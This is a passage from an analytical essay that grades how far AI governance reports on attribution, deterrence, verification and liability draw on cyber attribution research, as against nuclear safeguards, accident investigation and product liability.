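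The same list is a reason for caution about the report's main recommendation. Rice and Lindsey Curtet drew on five workshops and a survey of 50 people, mostly from a community that had formed around cyber security. Such a group was likely to find cyber policy a useful model. To their credit, they describe its slow negotiations and unenforced voluntary rules rather than presenting it as a success. They also note that the UN secretary-general called in 2023 for an independent body to hold states accountable for malicious cyber activity.

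Attribution matters most near the end of the report, where Rice and Lindsey Curtet use it to support a change in policy. They observe that AI rules focus on developers and largely leave out users, partly because misuse is hard to trace to the people responsible. They then cite reports in which Google and OpenAI had linked misuse of their models to particular groups, sometimes before any harm occurred. If developers can do this, governments can hold users to account as well, and need not place almost the whole burden on developers.

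This argument is sound for models that a company runs on its own servers, but much weaker for open-weight models, because the developer has no records of how people use them. It also relies on companies' accounts of their own investigations, as Rid and Buchanan's article did.

Attribution research could also have changed the Paris report's argument about deterrence. Rice and Lindsey Curtet write there that governments weaken deterrence by making so few public attributions. Egloff and Smeets had concluded in 2021 that more public attribution is not always better, and Baliga and colleagues had proved that better evidence about attackers can sometimes weaken deterrence. Rice and Lindsey Curtet's claim may still be right in many cases, but they needed to defend it against these objections.

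### Autonomous cyber agents

A 2026 report on AI agents that could conduct cyber operations for weeks without human oversight looks like the most promising place to find a grade-one passage, because it is about cyber conflict and has a 25-page bibliography. The bibliography includes three works by Herbert Lin and a book by Ben Buchanan, but it omits Lin's 2016 paper on attribution, Buchanan's article with Rid, and the work of Clark and Landau, Lindsay, Egloff and Eichensehr.

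*The Hacker and the State* (Buchanan, 2020) compares international politics to poker, in which a player can hint at a strong hand or secretly improve it, and argues that hacking is much better suited to secretly improving the hand. The report applies this argument to the threats of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that wants to prove it can disable a rival's data centre may have to reveal how it would get in, and the rival can then block that route.

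This is a documented case of an idea passing from research on cyber conflict into the debate about AI deterrence. The objection is also good, although it applies only to threats of cyber attack, because a state can show that it has missiles without making them useless. But the borrowed idea is about how states make threats believable, not about attribution, and it would hold even if every victim knew who had attacked it.

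The report cites no sources on attribution itself. It says agents are likely to make attackers harder to identify, because an agent could copy another group's language, working hours and perhaps its methods. It describes this as speculative but plausible, since an agent could switch styles more easily than a team of people. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes a similar argument, but adds that AI could also help investigators by connecting scattered pieces of evidence, perhaps quickly enough to identify an attacker close to the time of the incident. Political tensions, payments and the servers that control an operation would still provide clues.

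Both passages are close to what attribution researchers had been writing for years. The point about political tensions and payments resembles Rid and Buchanan's view that forensic evidence is only part of an investigation. But neither passage mentions an attribution study, and anyone familiar with false flags could have reached the same conclusions, so both are grade three.

The 2026 report does better on policy, where it earns grade two for drawing an explicit analogy with cyber policy. It calls for states to extend the UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace to autonomous agents. It also argues that the cyber insurance market showed that commercial pressure alone does not make companies behave responsibly if there are no good records to judge them by. It therefore suggests requiring developers to keep records that would let others verify where an agent came from and what happened to it.

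Their discussion of GTG-1002, the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, shows how much their interests differ from those of attribution researchers. They praise Anthropic for publishing its findings but want more detail about the attackers' methods, how often the AI failed and how to defend against it. In that passage they do not ask how Anthropic knew that the Chinese state was involved, which Rid and Buchanan would have considered one of the main things to explain.

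### Nuclear safeguards and AI verification

The evidence of borrowing is weakest in the verification reports of 2024 and 2025. Baker and colleagues trace their framework to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), not to cyber research. They started from the agency's distinction between *correct* and *complete* declarations. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A government that accurately reports ten kilograms of uranium while hiding another five has made a correct but incomplete declaration.

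The IAEA learned from Iraq how important it is to check that governments' declarations are complete. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared. After the war, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they had been visiting. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity in countries that accepted them.

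Most of Baker and colleagues' framework follows from this distinction. The framework tests correctness by checking the work a Prover has declared, and completeness by searching for undeclared work and hidden data centres. Rid and Buchanan's Q Model has no equivalent, because it starts with an intrusion and has no declaration to test.

Baker and colleagues briefly discuss attribution when they suggest that a cloud provider's failure to report a violation could be a sign of complicity. This suggestion comes from the reporting duties in their own scheme, so it gets grade three, although an attribution researcher might have made the same one. A passing reference to attribution research elsewhere in their report would not change the grade, because they state where the framework came from.

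The two verification papers from 2024 belong in the same grade. Scher and Thiergart's proposals to count chips and inspect data centres resemble arms control much more than forensic investigation. Wasil and colleagues warn about shell companies, which hide a customer much as a hijacked computer hides a hacker, but bank regulators were dealing with shell companies long before anyone rented AI chips.

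These writers looked to nuclear treaties because cyber diplomacy had produced norms and accusations, but no inspection system to copy. Nobody has found a good way to count hacking tools, whereas inspectors can count AI chips.

This also helps to explain why Baker and colleagues start from a nuclear model while Rice and Lindsey Curtet prefer a cyber one. They are working on different problems, so neither model is better for AI in general. A person who misuses an AI model through a stolen account is hard to find for the same reasons as a hacker, while a government that wants to hide a large training run has to hide a physical site.

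### Accidents, products and state responsibility

Some of the same ideas could also have come from accident investigation. Brundage and colleagues point out that passengers trust aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of manufacturers' publicity. Among other things, they want regulators to be able to establish what steps led to an accident involving a self-driving car. The audit trails they recommend would serve much the same purpose as a flight recorder. Their report acknowledges a debt to information security, but it also has an appendix on arms control, so it drew on several fields.

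Unlike cyber attribution, air accident investigation under international rules is meant to prevent future accidents and leaves blame and liability to others, so pilots and airlines can be more open with investigators. An AI incident system built on this model could collect a full account of what an agent did without deciding who was at fault. Courts or regulators would have to establish fault separately, and might need access to evidence that the investigators had promised to protect.

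Product liability is an older source for arguments about how to divide responsibility between developers and the companies they supply or buy from. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a New York court held Buick responsible for injuries to a driver whose car collapsed because of a defective wooden wheel. Another company had made the wheel and a dealer had sold the car, but Buick could have found the defect with a reasonable inspection. A lawyer could use the same reasoning, without drawing on cyber attribution research, to argue that a company should test a model it buys from someone else before building a product on it.

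The 2026 report on autonomous agents also raises the possibility of *strict liability* for states, which would make them responsible for certain harms without proof of carelessness. This would cover damage that no operator could have foreseen, which, according to the report, may fall outside the duty of due diligence. The law has long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Even under strict liability, somebody would still have to establish whose agent caused the damage.

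AI writers use the vocabulary of attribution most directly when they discuss legal attribution. Buchan, for example, separates attribution from causation, and Malik and colleagues apply the rules of state responsibility to autonomous cyber operations. But the main rules come from the International Law Commission and from cases about mines, rebels and hostages, and cyber lawyers borrowed them too. A lawyer who applies the "effective control" test to an AI agent is therefore drawing on the Nicaragua case, and only sometimes on cyber research.

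Rid and Buchanan also treated attribution as a problem that extends beyond cyberspace. They open their article with chemical weapons and a downed airliner, cases in which governments had to work out who was responsible while the suspects denied it. Their account of how investigators do this draws on the practice of intelligence agencies, which is much older than the internet. Some of what AI governance appears to share with their article may therefore come from these older sources.
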